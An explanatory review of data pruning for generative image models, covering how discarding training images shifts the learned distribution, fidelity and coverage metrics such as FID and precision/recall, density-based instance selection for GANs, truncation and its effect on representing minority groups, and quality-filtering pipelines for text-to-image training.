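# Data pruning for generative image models: sample quality against coverage and diversity

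## What it means to prune the training images of a generative model

A generative image model is a program that produces new images resembling the ones it learned from. Engineers build one by showing a neural network a large collection of images and adjusting the network until its outputs look as if they came from the same collection. The mix of images in the collection, including how often each kind appears, is the training distribution. Data pruning means discarding some of the images before training. The share discarded is the pruning ratio, the share kept is the retention ratio, and the rule or score used to choose which images to keep is the selection criterion.

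The most obvious reason to prune is to reduce the resources needed for training. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Diffusion Model Training under Minimal Budgets*, report that training from scratch usually takes millions of images and many days of graphics-processor time. Another reason is the quality of the data. DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor (2020), in *Instance Selection for GANs*, point out that gathering images is a noisy process and that many popular datasets were not assembled with image generation in mind. But a generative model imitates the mix of images it sees, so discarding some also changes what it will later produce, and disagreements about pruning start with this effect.

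### How an image generator learns its distribution

*Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models* (Briq, Wang and Kesselheim, 2024) describes generative modelling as building a sampler for an unknown distribution using only independent draws from it. A good sampler produces the right kinds of images at the right frequencies, so if one photograph in ten shows a street, about one output in ten should too. Most research on pruning for image generation concerns GANs and diffusion models.

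A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks in competition. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Writing $p$ for the training distribution, the two networks play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

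If there is no limit on what the generator and discriminator can represent, the game between them settles where the generated distribution equals the training distribution and the discriminator outputs one half (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Learning in this game resembles minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions (*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* on GANs, 2017). Real GANs often fall short of this ideal. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes mode collapse, in which the generator puts most of its output on a few prototypes and loses the variety of the real data. A GAN can therefore lose diversity even when its training images have not been pruned.

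A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the procedure takes a real image $x_0$, draws a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where the schedule $\alpha_t, \sigma_t$ makes the picture noisier as $t$ grows. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy picture, the time and a condition $c$ (a class label or a text description), and tries to predict the noise. Huang and colleagues give the loss as

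$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies its network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The training images enter the loss only through the average over $x_0$, so pruning affects the model by changing which images the loss is averaged over.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced classifier-free guidance, which combines predictions made with and without the condition to improve sample quality at generation time, but reduces diversity. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the side effect of this widely used technique on a two-dimensional toy distribution, where it removes outliers but also concentrates the samples in the centre.

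### Pruning as a change of distribution

Let $S$ be the full set of training images and $S' \subset S$ the part that a selection criterion keeps. Write $w(x)=1$ if the criterion keeps image $x$ and $w(x)=0$ if it drops it. A model that trains on $S'$ no longer has $p(x)$ as its target. Its target is

$$p'(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\int w(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $Z$ is just the retention ratio, there to make the total come to one. The simplest criteria are thresholds. DeVries and colleagues give every image a score $H$ and keep those above some value $\psi$, so that $w(x)=1$ exactly when the score exceeds $\psi$. They are open about the consequence, writing that their method "purposefully redefines the target distribution".

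An invented collection makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose it holds 1,000 photographs, of which 900 are studio portraits and 100 are street photographs. If a criterion keeps a fraction $r_g$ of each group $g$, and the group's share was $\pi_g$, its new share is

$$\pi_g' = \frac{\pi_g r_g}{\sum_h \pi_h r_h}.$$

The denominator is the average survival rate. A group that survives at the average rate keeps its share, and one that survives at half the average rate ends up with half its share. For example, a criterion that keeps 55% of the portraits (495) and 5% of the street photographs (5) retains half the collection and cuts the street share from 10% to 1%. Reweighting makes some kept images count more in training by letting $w$ take values other than 0 and 1. It could bring the five street photographs back up to 10% of the training signal, but it would not recover the 95 that were removed.

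Random pruning is an important special case. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for picking small representative subsets, defines random selection as keeping every image with the same probability, one minus the pruning ratio. Because $w$ is then constant, it cancels against $Z$ and $p'$ equals $p$. Random pruning therefore shrinks the sample without changing the target distribution, although the mix of images in any one sample varies by chance. A random half of the invented collection will contain about 50 street photographs, usually between 40 and 60. A random 50 images will contain about five, and anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. Researchers therefore compare a pruning criterion with a random baseline, which is a random subset of the same size, to separate the effect of having fewer images from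 the effect of having a different mix.

Some criteria consider images together instead of scoring each one separately. K-center selection, for instance, looks for a subset that leaves every image in the collection close to at least one kept image, so whether an image is kept depends on which others the algorithm has already chosen. The formula for $p'$ still describes the outcome of this selection, but not the procedure.

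Much of the older work on pruning concerned classifiers, and its lessons carry over only in part to generators. If the images have labels $y$ and the pruning criterion depends on the image alone, the surviving pairs follow $p'(x,y) = w(x)p(x,y)/Z$. Dividing by $p'(x)$ cancels $w$ and $Z$, so $p'(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$ for every image that survives. Pruning therefore does not change the right label for a kept image, and a classifier can do well on a badly distorted subset as long as the subset still determines the boundary between classes. A generator has to learn the distribution of the images itself, which pruning changes from $p(x)$ to $w(x)p(x)/Z$.

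*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best training subset for a classifier can have a very different makeup from the full dataset. It analyses a simple setting in which a flat boundary splits points into two classes, and ranks each point by its margin, roughly its distance from the boundary. When data are plentiful, keeping only the points closest to the boundary gives a much lower test error than random pruning, because those points carry the most information about where the boundary lies. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy points far from the boundary. A generator trained only on the close points would be trained to produce borderline cases. *Geometry-Aware Dataset Condensation for Diffusion Model Training* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion training is based on maximising the likelihood of the data, which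 requires matching the whole distribution, while classification requires only the boundaries.

Some experimental evidence supports this. The supplement to *Accelerating Diffusion Model Training under Minimal Budgets* reports that diffusion models produce severely degraded images when trained on the output of SRe²L and RDED, two methods for compressing datasets that do very well in classification. The evidence is indirect because both methods synthesise or rework images, whereas pruning only discards them.

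### Embeddings and clusters

A criterion that keeps "typical" images, or a "representative" set, needs a way to tell which images are alike. Raw pixels are a poor guide. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) note in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that shifting an image by one pixel can put it at a large pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, even though the two look identical to a person. Researchers therefore compare the images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from each image. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together.

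Which images count as similar depends on the network that computes the embeddings. Inception-v3 was trained to recognise the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and DINO was trained on images without labels. If an embedding does not capture a property, a pruning criterion based on that embedding can protect or target the property only by accident.

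K-means clustering is the usual way to group embeddings. The user chooses a number $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ provisional centres, assigns each image to its closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This tends to keep the sum of squared distances between images and their centres small. Briq and colleagues use 1,000 clusters for ImageNet, one per category, and 24 for CelebA-HQ, a set of about 28,000 celebrity portraits, after looking at how that sum falls as $k$ grows. They can then rank the images in each cluster by distance from its centre, which serves as a measure of how typical each image is.

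The clusters may not match the kinds of image a person would name. On the invented collection with $k=2$, the algorithm could well split the 900 portraits into dark and light backdrops and divide the street photographs between the two clusters, if that gave a smaller total distance than separating portraits from street photographs.

### Fidelity, diversity, coverage and representation

People often say that pruning "hurts diversity" or "improves quality", and these words cover four different properties. The invented collection separates them.

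Fidelity is how realistic and well formed individual outputs are. A model that returns a thousand sharp, near-identical portraits has high fidelity but little diversity.

Diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another. A model that produces portraits, horses and melted shapes in equal number has diverse outputs, even though nothing in the collection resembles the horses or the shapes.

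Coverage is how much of the original training distribution the model's outputs reach. If 90% of the collection is portraits and the rest is street scenes, a model that produces every sort of portrait but no streets covers 90% of it. That model might still look very diverse to someone scrolling through its faces. Moser and colleagues define a similar measure for the kept subset itself, as the share of the data distribution within a fixed distance of some kept image.

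Representation is the share and quality of outputs that show a given group of people, place or subject. Suppose a tenth of a model's outputs are street scenes, which is the correct share, but they are blurry while the other outputs are sharp. Average fidelity drops only slightly because nine outputs in ten are fine, but street scenes are still poorly represented. Representation is the only one of the four that requires someone to specify which groups matter.

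### The scores

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* that a generator has two separate goals, producing samples faithful to the training examples and matching their variation, and that the most popular scores combine both into one number. Work on pruning repeatedly uses six measures, or pairs of measures, none of which measures representation directly.

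**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from Heusel and colleagues. It embeds the real and the generated images with Inception-v3, summarises each set by its mean and covariance as if it followed a Gaussian distribution, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $m, C$ for the generated images and $m_w, C_w$ for the real ones. Lower is better. If the embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Let the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with the right mean and half the spread then scores 0.25, and so does a model with the right spread whose mean is off by 0.5. One has lost variety and the other has a systematic flaw, and FID gives both the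 same mark.

**The Inception Score** is computed only from generated images. A classifier assigns each image class probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, and the score is the exponential of the average divergence between these and the overall class mix $p(y)$, with higher scores being better. A model that produces unmistakable pictures of ten ImageNet categories in equal number scores 10, and one that produces only a single category scores 1. DeVries and colleagues note that a model that repeated one good picture per category would still score well.

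**Precision and recall** measure sample quality and coverage separately. In the version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, each real image's embedding is the centre of a sphere that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and together the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside that region. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region built in the same way from generated images. A model that makes only portraits, well formed and as varied as the real ones, would have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0.9. Some researchers report the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two.

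**Density**, proposed by Naeem and colleagues, refines precision. An isolated real image has a very large sphere, and precision counts any generated image inside it as realistic. Density counts how many spheres around real images contain each generated image and divides by $k$. With $k=5$, a generated portrait inside ten spheres contributes 2, whereas an odd picture inside one oversized sphere contributes 0.2. Precision would count each as 1.

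**The Coverage metric**, also by Naeem and colleagues, is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. If generated images fall in the spheres of 870 portraits and 20 street photographs from the invented collection, the Coverage metric is 0.89. Even a model that matches the real distribution exactly scores slightly below 1, at about 0.97 with 10,000 real images, 10,000 generated images and $k=5$.

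**The Vendi score**, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, needs no real images and no classifier. The user chooses a similarity function, which yields a matrix $K$ of similarities among the $n$ generated images. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

which one can read as the effective number of different images. Take a crude similarity of 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Then 900 portraits and 100 street photographs score 1.38, an even split scores 2, and portraits alone score 1. With no reference set, 500 portraits and 500 horses also score 2, which is why the Vendi score measures diversity and not coverage.

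Every score that uses real images depends on which real images are chosen. DeVries and colleagues always compare against the original training distribution, because a pruned reference could be trivially easy to match.

### Four aims for a selection criterion

What should a criterion do to the invented collection? The table gives one plausible result for each of four aims.

| Aim | Portraits kept | Street photographs kept | Total kept | Street share |
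|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dense or attractive core | 495 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Keep the original proportions | 450 | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Equalise the proportions | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Keep nearly everything | 891 | 99 | 990 | 10% |

The dispute is partly over whether the model should learn the original 9:1 mix. Those who want to keep the original proportions, or nearly all the images, think it should, while those who want only the core, or equal shares, see the mix as an accident of how the images were collected and try to change it.

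There are two ways to keep the core of a dataset. Density-based selection keeps images with many close neighbours in embedding space, so the studio portraits, with their similar framing and backdrops, would crowd out the scattered street scenes. A quality filter keeps images that score well on looks, sharpness, caption match or safety. *EigDiff* (2026) summarises a prominent case in which Dai and colleagues filtered images for offensive content, aesthetic score, caption match, overlaid text and image size, then picked from the remaining candidates by hand. They found that further training on the resulting very small, highly appealing set substantially improved a text-to-image model. Density-based selection may keep a dull passport-style portrait and drop a superb night scene that has few close neighbours, while a quality filter may do the reverse.

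Pruning that keeps the original proportions aims to make a small copy of the full set. Huang and colleagues sort each class by how hard its images are to denoise and take every $k$-th one, starting from the easy end, to make subsets of 0.8% to 8% of ImageNet. Cui and colleagues search for the subset whose distribution of embeddings is closest to that of the full set, but they deliberately leave sparse regions unmatched, which shifts their selection somewhat towards the core. A subset can also match the proportions between groups and still lack variety within them. Briq and colleagues take images from each cluster in proportion to its size, but their main variant takes those closest to the cluster's centre. In the example of portraits and streets, with one cluster for each kind, this variant would keep the 450 most ordinary portraits and the 50 most ordinary streets.

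Equalising the proportions means taking the same number of images from every cluster, in the hope that the model will render rare kinds as reliably as common ones. The size of the smallest cluster limits how many images can be kept from each of the others. If there are only 100 street photographs, at most 100 portraits can stay, and the pruning ratio is 80% even if a lower one was intended.

The curator can remove only unusable images, say ten corrupted files, and add a quality label to the condition $c$ for each remaining image. The blurred street photographs stay in the training set, and the user uses the label to request a sharp one at generation time. Because this approach keeps nearly every image, it gives up most of the training compute that pruning could save.

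## The case for keeping the most typical images

Density-based selection for image generators began with DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor. They called their method instance selection, a term from research on classifiers, and tested it on GANs, the leading image generators in 2020. Earlier work had shrunk GAN training sets by random choice, without a significant gain. DeVries and colleagues gave a reason to expect that a well-chosen subset would work better than the full dataset. Diffusion models have since displaced GANs. They were more stable to train and soon overtook GANs on quality and diversity, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of the field. Most of the evidence below comes from GANs, and it is unclear how much of it applies to diffusion models.

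### The capacity argument

Some regions of embedding space hold many training images and others hold very few. A generator has little to learn from in the sparse regions, so its outputs there tend to look wrong. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the face generator StyleGAN, calls this a significant open problem for all generative modelling. Users reject bad outputs or sample in a way that avoids them. A network's number of parameters limits how much it can represent (its capacity). DeVries and colleagues conclude that the capacity and training time spent on sparse regions are mostly wasted, and that it is better to delete the images in those regions before training.

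They tested the premise by treating the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as 1,000 small datasets. For each class, they generated 700 images with BigGAN, a large model introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018). They then computed the FID between these images and 700 real ones. The denser a class was in embedding space, the better its FID.

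This correlation probably makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN gets a good FID on lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, because a class with little variation produces a low FID even when the model misses much of that variation. Dense classes would then score well partly for reasons unrelated to how well the model learned them.

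Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*. They trained GANs on handwritten digits, most of them red and a few green. The GANs covered a smaller share of the green digits than of the red ones, and the gap widened as green digits became scarcer. I think the claim that GANs render rare things badly is well supported.

### How the method scores an image

A pretrained network $F$ turns each image $x$ into an embedding $e = F(x)$. A scoring function $H$ then estimates how densely populated the neighbourhood of $e$ is, and the curator keeps the images with the highest scores, such as the top half of each class.

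The main version of $H$ fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and uses the log-likelihood of each image:

$$H(e) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln|\Sigma| + (e-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu) + d\ln(2\pi)\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Within one class only the middle term differs from image to image. It is the squared distance from the class average, measured relative to how much the class varies in each direction. If the embedding were a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping the top half would mean keeping everything between about −0.67 and 0.67.

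A Gaussian has only one peak, so this score measures closeness to the average. If a class had two common poses, an odd image halfway between them could outscore images of either pose. DeVries and colleagues also tried two other scores. One uses probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a simplified Gaussian that models in detail only the directions accounting for 95% of the variance and treats the rest as uniform noise. The other is the negative of the distance from an image to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so images in crowded regions score higher. It depends only on local crowding, so it can rate both poses highly. In the same experiment, the three scores led to similar FIDs of 12.6, 13.2 and 13.1.

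The highest-scoring photographs of red foxes in ImageNet are similarly cropped around the fox's face. The lowest-scoring ones show odd viewpoints, often with something blocking part of the animal. Some of these may still be good photographs of foxes.

Selecting within each class removes the same share of images from every class, so the proportions between classes stay the same and the dataset narrows only within them. In the invented collection, the street photographs would keep their 10% share only if they had their own class label.

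### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the main results. SAGAN is a fairly small GAN, and DeVries and colleagues shrank it further to save computation. "Densest half" means the top 50% of each class by Gaussian score.

| Model and resolution | Training images | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, 64×64 | All | 21.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SAGAN, 64×64 | Random half | 22.8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
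| SAGAN, 64×64 | Densest half | 12.6 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| BigGAN, 128×128 | All | 11.5 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| BigGAN, 128×128 | Densest half | 9.6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| BigGAN, 256×256 | All | 9.8 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| BigGAN, 256×256 | Densest half | 10.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

At 64×64, the result looks excellent. FID fell by about 40% and recall barely changed. Training on a random half of the images gave slightly worse results than training on the full set, so the gain came from the choice of images rather than the smaller dataset.

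Recall fell more at 128×128, from 0.66 to 0.50, but training on the same eight graphics processors took 3.7 days instead of 14.8. DeVries and colleagues also cut the batch size, the number of images the model processes per update, from 2,048 to 256, because large batches hurt the model trained on the pruned set. They did not train on a random half at this resolution, so the table doesn't show how much of the reduction in training time a random subset with small batches would have achieved.

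At 256×256, they compared their model with the published BigGAN, which is twice its size. Their model had a slightly worse FID and a recall of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for BigGAN. But it trained in 10.7 days on four GPUs, and they estimate that the baseline would have needed one to two months on the same machine.

FID can improve while recall falls, which is awkward for anyone who relies on FID. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer who accepted the paper by DeVries and colleagues considered this its real finding.

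In a longer experiment, ten SAGANs were trained at 64×64, each on a different share of the data. FID improved from 17.2 with all the data to 9.1 with 40% kept, then worsened to 9.8 with 30%, 12.4 with 20% and 19.2 with 10%, which is worse than with no pruning. The Coverage metric stopped improving at about the same place, so the gains ended once roughly 60 to 70% of the images had been removed. Recall fell by 0.04 when the first half of the data was discarded, and by another 0.29 between 50% and 10% kept. Some of the most heavily pruned models collapsed early in training, probably because the discriminator had overfitted the small set of images.

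The model trained on 40% of the data also beat the previous best FID at this resolution, about 9.7, with 24 million parameters against 53 million. DeVries and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning frees capacity for the dense regions. It is some evidence, but averages over all outputs can also improve because the model produces fewer images from the sparse regions. Suppose that, before pruning, 77% of a model's outputs from the dense half of the distribution were realistic and 55% of those from the sparse half. Precision would be 0.66. A model that stopped producing the sparse half would score 0.77, the same rise as in the table, even if its images from the dense half were no better. Separating the two explanations would require comparing outputs from the dense regions alone, before and after pruning.

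The scores also involve some circularity, because Inception-v3 supplied the embeddings both for selecting the training images and for scoring the results. DeVries and colleagues acknowledge that this may give the pruned model some advantage, and their comparisons allow a rough estimate of it. FID was 14.6 when they selected images with ResNet-50, a different network also trained on ImageNet, and 16.7 with a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Both are clearly better than the full set's 21.4, so the overlap explains only part of the gain, perhaps a quarter to a half if the whole difference is due to the overlap. An Inception-v3 with random weights gave 21.9, about the same as no selection, which confirms that the method needs an embedding that captures what the images show.

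A reviewer of DeVries and colleagues' paper asked for a test less tied to these embeddings, the classification accuracy score, which measures how well a classifier trained only on generated images recognises real ones. The classifier was right 9.2% of the time when trained on images from the full-data BigGAN at 128×128, and 8.4% when trained on images from the pruned one. DeVries and colleagues stress that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point even though half the data had been removed. The reviewer considered the harm significant and pointed out that both scores were far below published results. I don't think the test can show much about rare images with a baseline this weak, and DeVries and colleagues suggest that neither model produces recognisable outliers.

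The practical benefit is easier to accept. Another reviewer objected on principle that researchers should improve their models until they can handle the outliers, and called pruning "a bit of a cop-out", but still scored the paper favourably because so few groups could afford to train large models. Some later papers used the method to clean their data. *3D generation on ImageNet* (2023) used it to cut collections of dog and horse photographs to 40,000 images each, and removed two thirds of the ImageNet images before training. All the competing 3D models trained on the same filtered data, so the paper shows that people found pruning useful but does not test its effect again.

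### The truncation trick

GAN users could already trade diversity for fidelity with the truncation trick. In training, each of the generator's random input numbers $z$ usually comes from a standard Gaussian distribution. Brock and colleagues found that they could improve a trained model's images by redrawing any number whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold. As the threshold approaches zero, $z$ becomes almost constant and the model makes nearly the same picture of each class every time.

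StyleGAN uses a variant. Its generator first converts $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, and truncation pulls this code towards its average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \tau\,(w - \bar{w}).$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ changes nothing, and $\tau = 0$ turns every output into the same average face.

Truncation affects the scores much as pruning does. For BigGAN at 256×256, FID was 8.7 without truncation, 7.7 at the best threshold, and about 25 at the threshold that maximised the Inception Score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured StyleGAN over the whole range of truncation. Precision was high and recall was zero at full truncation, and recall rose as they relaxed it.

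Unlike pruning, truncation can be adjusted after training. A user who wants more than fox faces can raise the threshold to get the unusual viewpoints back, at whatever quality the model learned. A pruned model has no such setting because it never trained on those images, and a third reviewer objected to the method for this reason. However, truncation worked on only 16% of Brock and colleagues' models until they added a penalty during training, which raised the share to 60%. It also saves no training time, which is pruning's main advantage. DeVries and colleagues found that combining the two improved fidelity more than either did alone.

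Pruning for typicality makes most sense for someone who can't afford to train on everything and is sure that nobody will want the unusual images later. Someone who already has a model trained on the full set can get much of the same benefit from truncation, and can turn it off if unusual images are wanted.

### Does the argument hold for diffusion models?

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that the training objective heavily penalises a diffusion model for leaving out any part of the data, but the sparse parts contain too few examples to learn from. The model therefore covers regions it can't render well. When they trained a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional toy distribution, it produced many points well outside the true shape, which would correspond to broken images. They regard classifier-free guidance as a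 form of truncation that pulls samples away from these regions.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" weakens the argument that capacity spent on sparse regions is wasted. Its method steers a model away from the predictions of a smaller, less trained version of itself. The weaker version tends to make the same mistakes in the same places, only larger, so the difference between the two predictions points towards better images. On a toy distribution, this removed the outliers without dropping any branch of the data. On ImageNet at 512×512, it achieved an FID of 1.25, a record at the time. If a correction that takes little compute at generation time can fix poorly learned regions, there is less reason to remove their images before training, except to save compute.

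Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, reversed the sign of the Gaussian log-likelihood that DeVries and colleagues use to discard images, and used it to steer a diffusion model towards the images that instance selection would remove. The model produced realistic new images there, and the researchers found no sign that it was copying its training data. Strong steering alone gave poor images, so they added a second signal from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) reports similar steering without retraining, on a dataset of very small photographs. Diffusion models thus seem able to generate good images in sparse regions, though with more difficulty. These experiments all used models trained on unpruned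 data, so they don't settle how a diffusion model performs after Gaussian selection.

The capacity argument is also still made in a narrower form, in which the limited resource is space in the training subset. Cui and colleagues, who build very small subsets for diffusion training, argue that an image that doesn't clearly show its class takes up some of that space. When they removed the part of their criterion that guards against such images, the main effect was a lower Inception Score. The argument is more convincing for a subset of a few images per class than for half of ImageNet.

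### Who is typical?

DeVries and colleagues warn that their method amplifies dataset bias. Generated images will mostly reflect the majority of the training set and may leave out poorly represented content completely. They say a curator can counter this by balancing the training set before selecting from it, or by collecting more diverse data.

Truncation gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to judge the perceived race of people in a widely used set of face photographs and in images from a StyleGAN model trained on it. About 4% of the training faces were Black, and the untruncated model closely preserved the original mix. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces fell to zero. When the training set was 80% Black, truncation increased that share, so truncation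 favours whichever group is in the majority. Annotators also rated the more truncated images as better, so a developer who looked only at quality would have had no reason to truncate less. The study tested truncation rather than pruning, but the untruncated model's close match to its training mix suggests that a generator would reproduce a mix skewed by pruning just as closely.

Lee and colleagues accept that GANs render minority groups badly, but recommend emphasizing those groups in training instead of pruning them. They use the discriminator's output during training to estimate which real images the generator underrepresents, then sample those images more often. In their experiments, this improved both the coverage and the quality of minority groups. The method doesn't shrink the dataset, so it can't replace pruning for someone short of compute, but it shows that poor coverage of rare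 images is partly due to how the model is trained.

Balancing group sizes before pruning gives limited protection, because groups of equal size can differ in density. Suppose a curator cuts the invented collection to 100 portraits and 100 street photographs, then keeps the half of the images that are closest to their fifth-nearest neighbour. The portraits resemble one another far more than the street photographs do, so nearly all the images kept will be portraits. To protect the street photographs, the curator has to select within each group separately, which requires a label for every group that matters. DeVries and colleagues had labels for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, but not for the unusual viewpoints within them.

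## The case for keeping the best-looking images in text-to-image training

Developers of text-to-image models rarely have labels for every group that matters. They start with billions of web images and whatever captions came with them, and many of the images are blurry, tiny, watermarked or duplicated. Most developers prune the pool with quality filters, which score each image separately. The argument for filtering is that a model's outputs resemble its training images, so it should be trained on the kind of images users want.

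### How a filtering pipeline works

The fastest filtering rules usually run first, so that the slower ones have fewer images to examine. Some check only whether the file opens, how many pixels it has, or how bright it is. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a slightly more sophisticated test, in which the pipeline compresses each image as a JPEG and discards those with abnormally few bytes per pixel, because few bytes often indicate compression damage or very little detail.

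Other rules need a trained network. A classifier looks for nudity and violence, a detector looks for watermarks, and a text reader measures how much of the picture writing covers. For caption match, CLIP turns the image and its caption into embeddings $u$ and $v$, and the filter computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{match} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A caption filter gives a photograph of a dog a low score if its caption is "IMG_2041", however good the photograph. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) argue that early caption filters now throw away useful images, because a captioning model can write a better caption. *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's report on a model designed to be cheap to train, describes using GPT-4.1 to write new captions of about 109 words each for 800 million images.

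The table follows a hypothetical batch of 1,000 web images. The counts are invented, but most of the thresholds come from real pipelines described in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), *MONET* (2026) and *Mage-Flow* (2026).

| Stage | Rule | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and safety | File opens; unsafe-content score at most 0.1 | 50 | 950 |
| Resolution | At least 512×512 pixels | 570 | 380 |
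| Shape and brightness | Width-to-height ratio from 0.33 to 3; brightness from 0.1 to 0.9 | 20 | 360 |
| Watermarks | Watermark score below 0.5 | 60 | 300 |
| Duplicates | No near-copy among the images already kept | 40 | 260 |
| Caption match | Cosine above a cut-off | 60 | 200 |
| Looks | Aesthetic score at least 5 | 100 | 100 |

An image that breaks two rules is counted only under the first. Reordering the stages would therefore change the "dropped" column but not the final hundred, duplicates aside. The resolution rule removes the most images here, and it can remove a larger share in practice. *ROVI* (2025), a dataset drawn from public web collections, required more than 1024×1024 pixels, and only 4.7% of images passed.

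### Aesthetic predictors

The last stage relies on an aesthetic predictor, a small model that sits on top of image embeddings. People first rate a sample of images for looks. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $r_i$ is the average rating of image $x_i$, the simplest predictor is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, with weights that bring it as close as possible to the ratings:

$$s(x) = a\cdot e(x) + b, \qquad \min_{a,b}\sum_i \big(s(x_i)-r_i\big)^2.$$

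Once the embeddings exist, scoring another billion images for visual appeal takes very little compute. LAION, a non-profit that publishes large web image collections, released a widely used predictor of these scores in 2022.

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) plots the scores of 39 million LAION images, which form a roughly Gaussian curve centred near 5. Colourless images crowded with text scored low, while paintings and professional-looking photographs scored high. On a curve like this, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many images are kept. Suppose the 200 images that reach the last stage of the invented pipeline have scores with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8. A threshold of 5 keeps 100 of them, 6 keeps about 21, and 6.5 keeps about 6.

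*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes another way to score images, using a predictor inspired by Elo ratings in chess that learns from comparisons between pairs of images. In the usual form of such a model, the probability that people prefer image $i$ to image $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$, so people prefer an image that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a pipeline that needs no ratings. A vision-language model compares each image with phrases such as "a professional photograph with great composition" and "an ugly poorly composed image". The threshold is lenient, requiring only an estimated 5% probability that the image is attractive.

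All of these scores depend on which image features the underlying network detects. A predictor trained on ratings also learns the raters' taste, including any preference for pictures of certain people and subjects.

### How much the pipelines keep

Recent pipelines differ widely in how much they discard. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) starts from more than 10 billion images and removes small, broken, badly exposed and AI-generated ones. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a much smaller collection for an Arabic-language system, filtered for quality, relevance, safety and watermarks.

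| Pipeline | Images at the start | Images kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | Over 10 billion | Nearly 5 billion | Under 45% |
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | 1.18 billion | 513 million | 43% |
| *Fanar 2.0* | About 1.3 million | 480,000 | 37% |
| *WeLM-Image* | About 5 billion | 0.6 billion | 12% |
| *MONET*, LAION and COYO images | About 2.8 billion | 91 million | 3% |
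| *ROVI* | Billions | 1 million | About 0.1% before removing duplicates |

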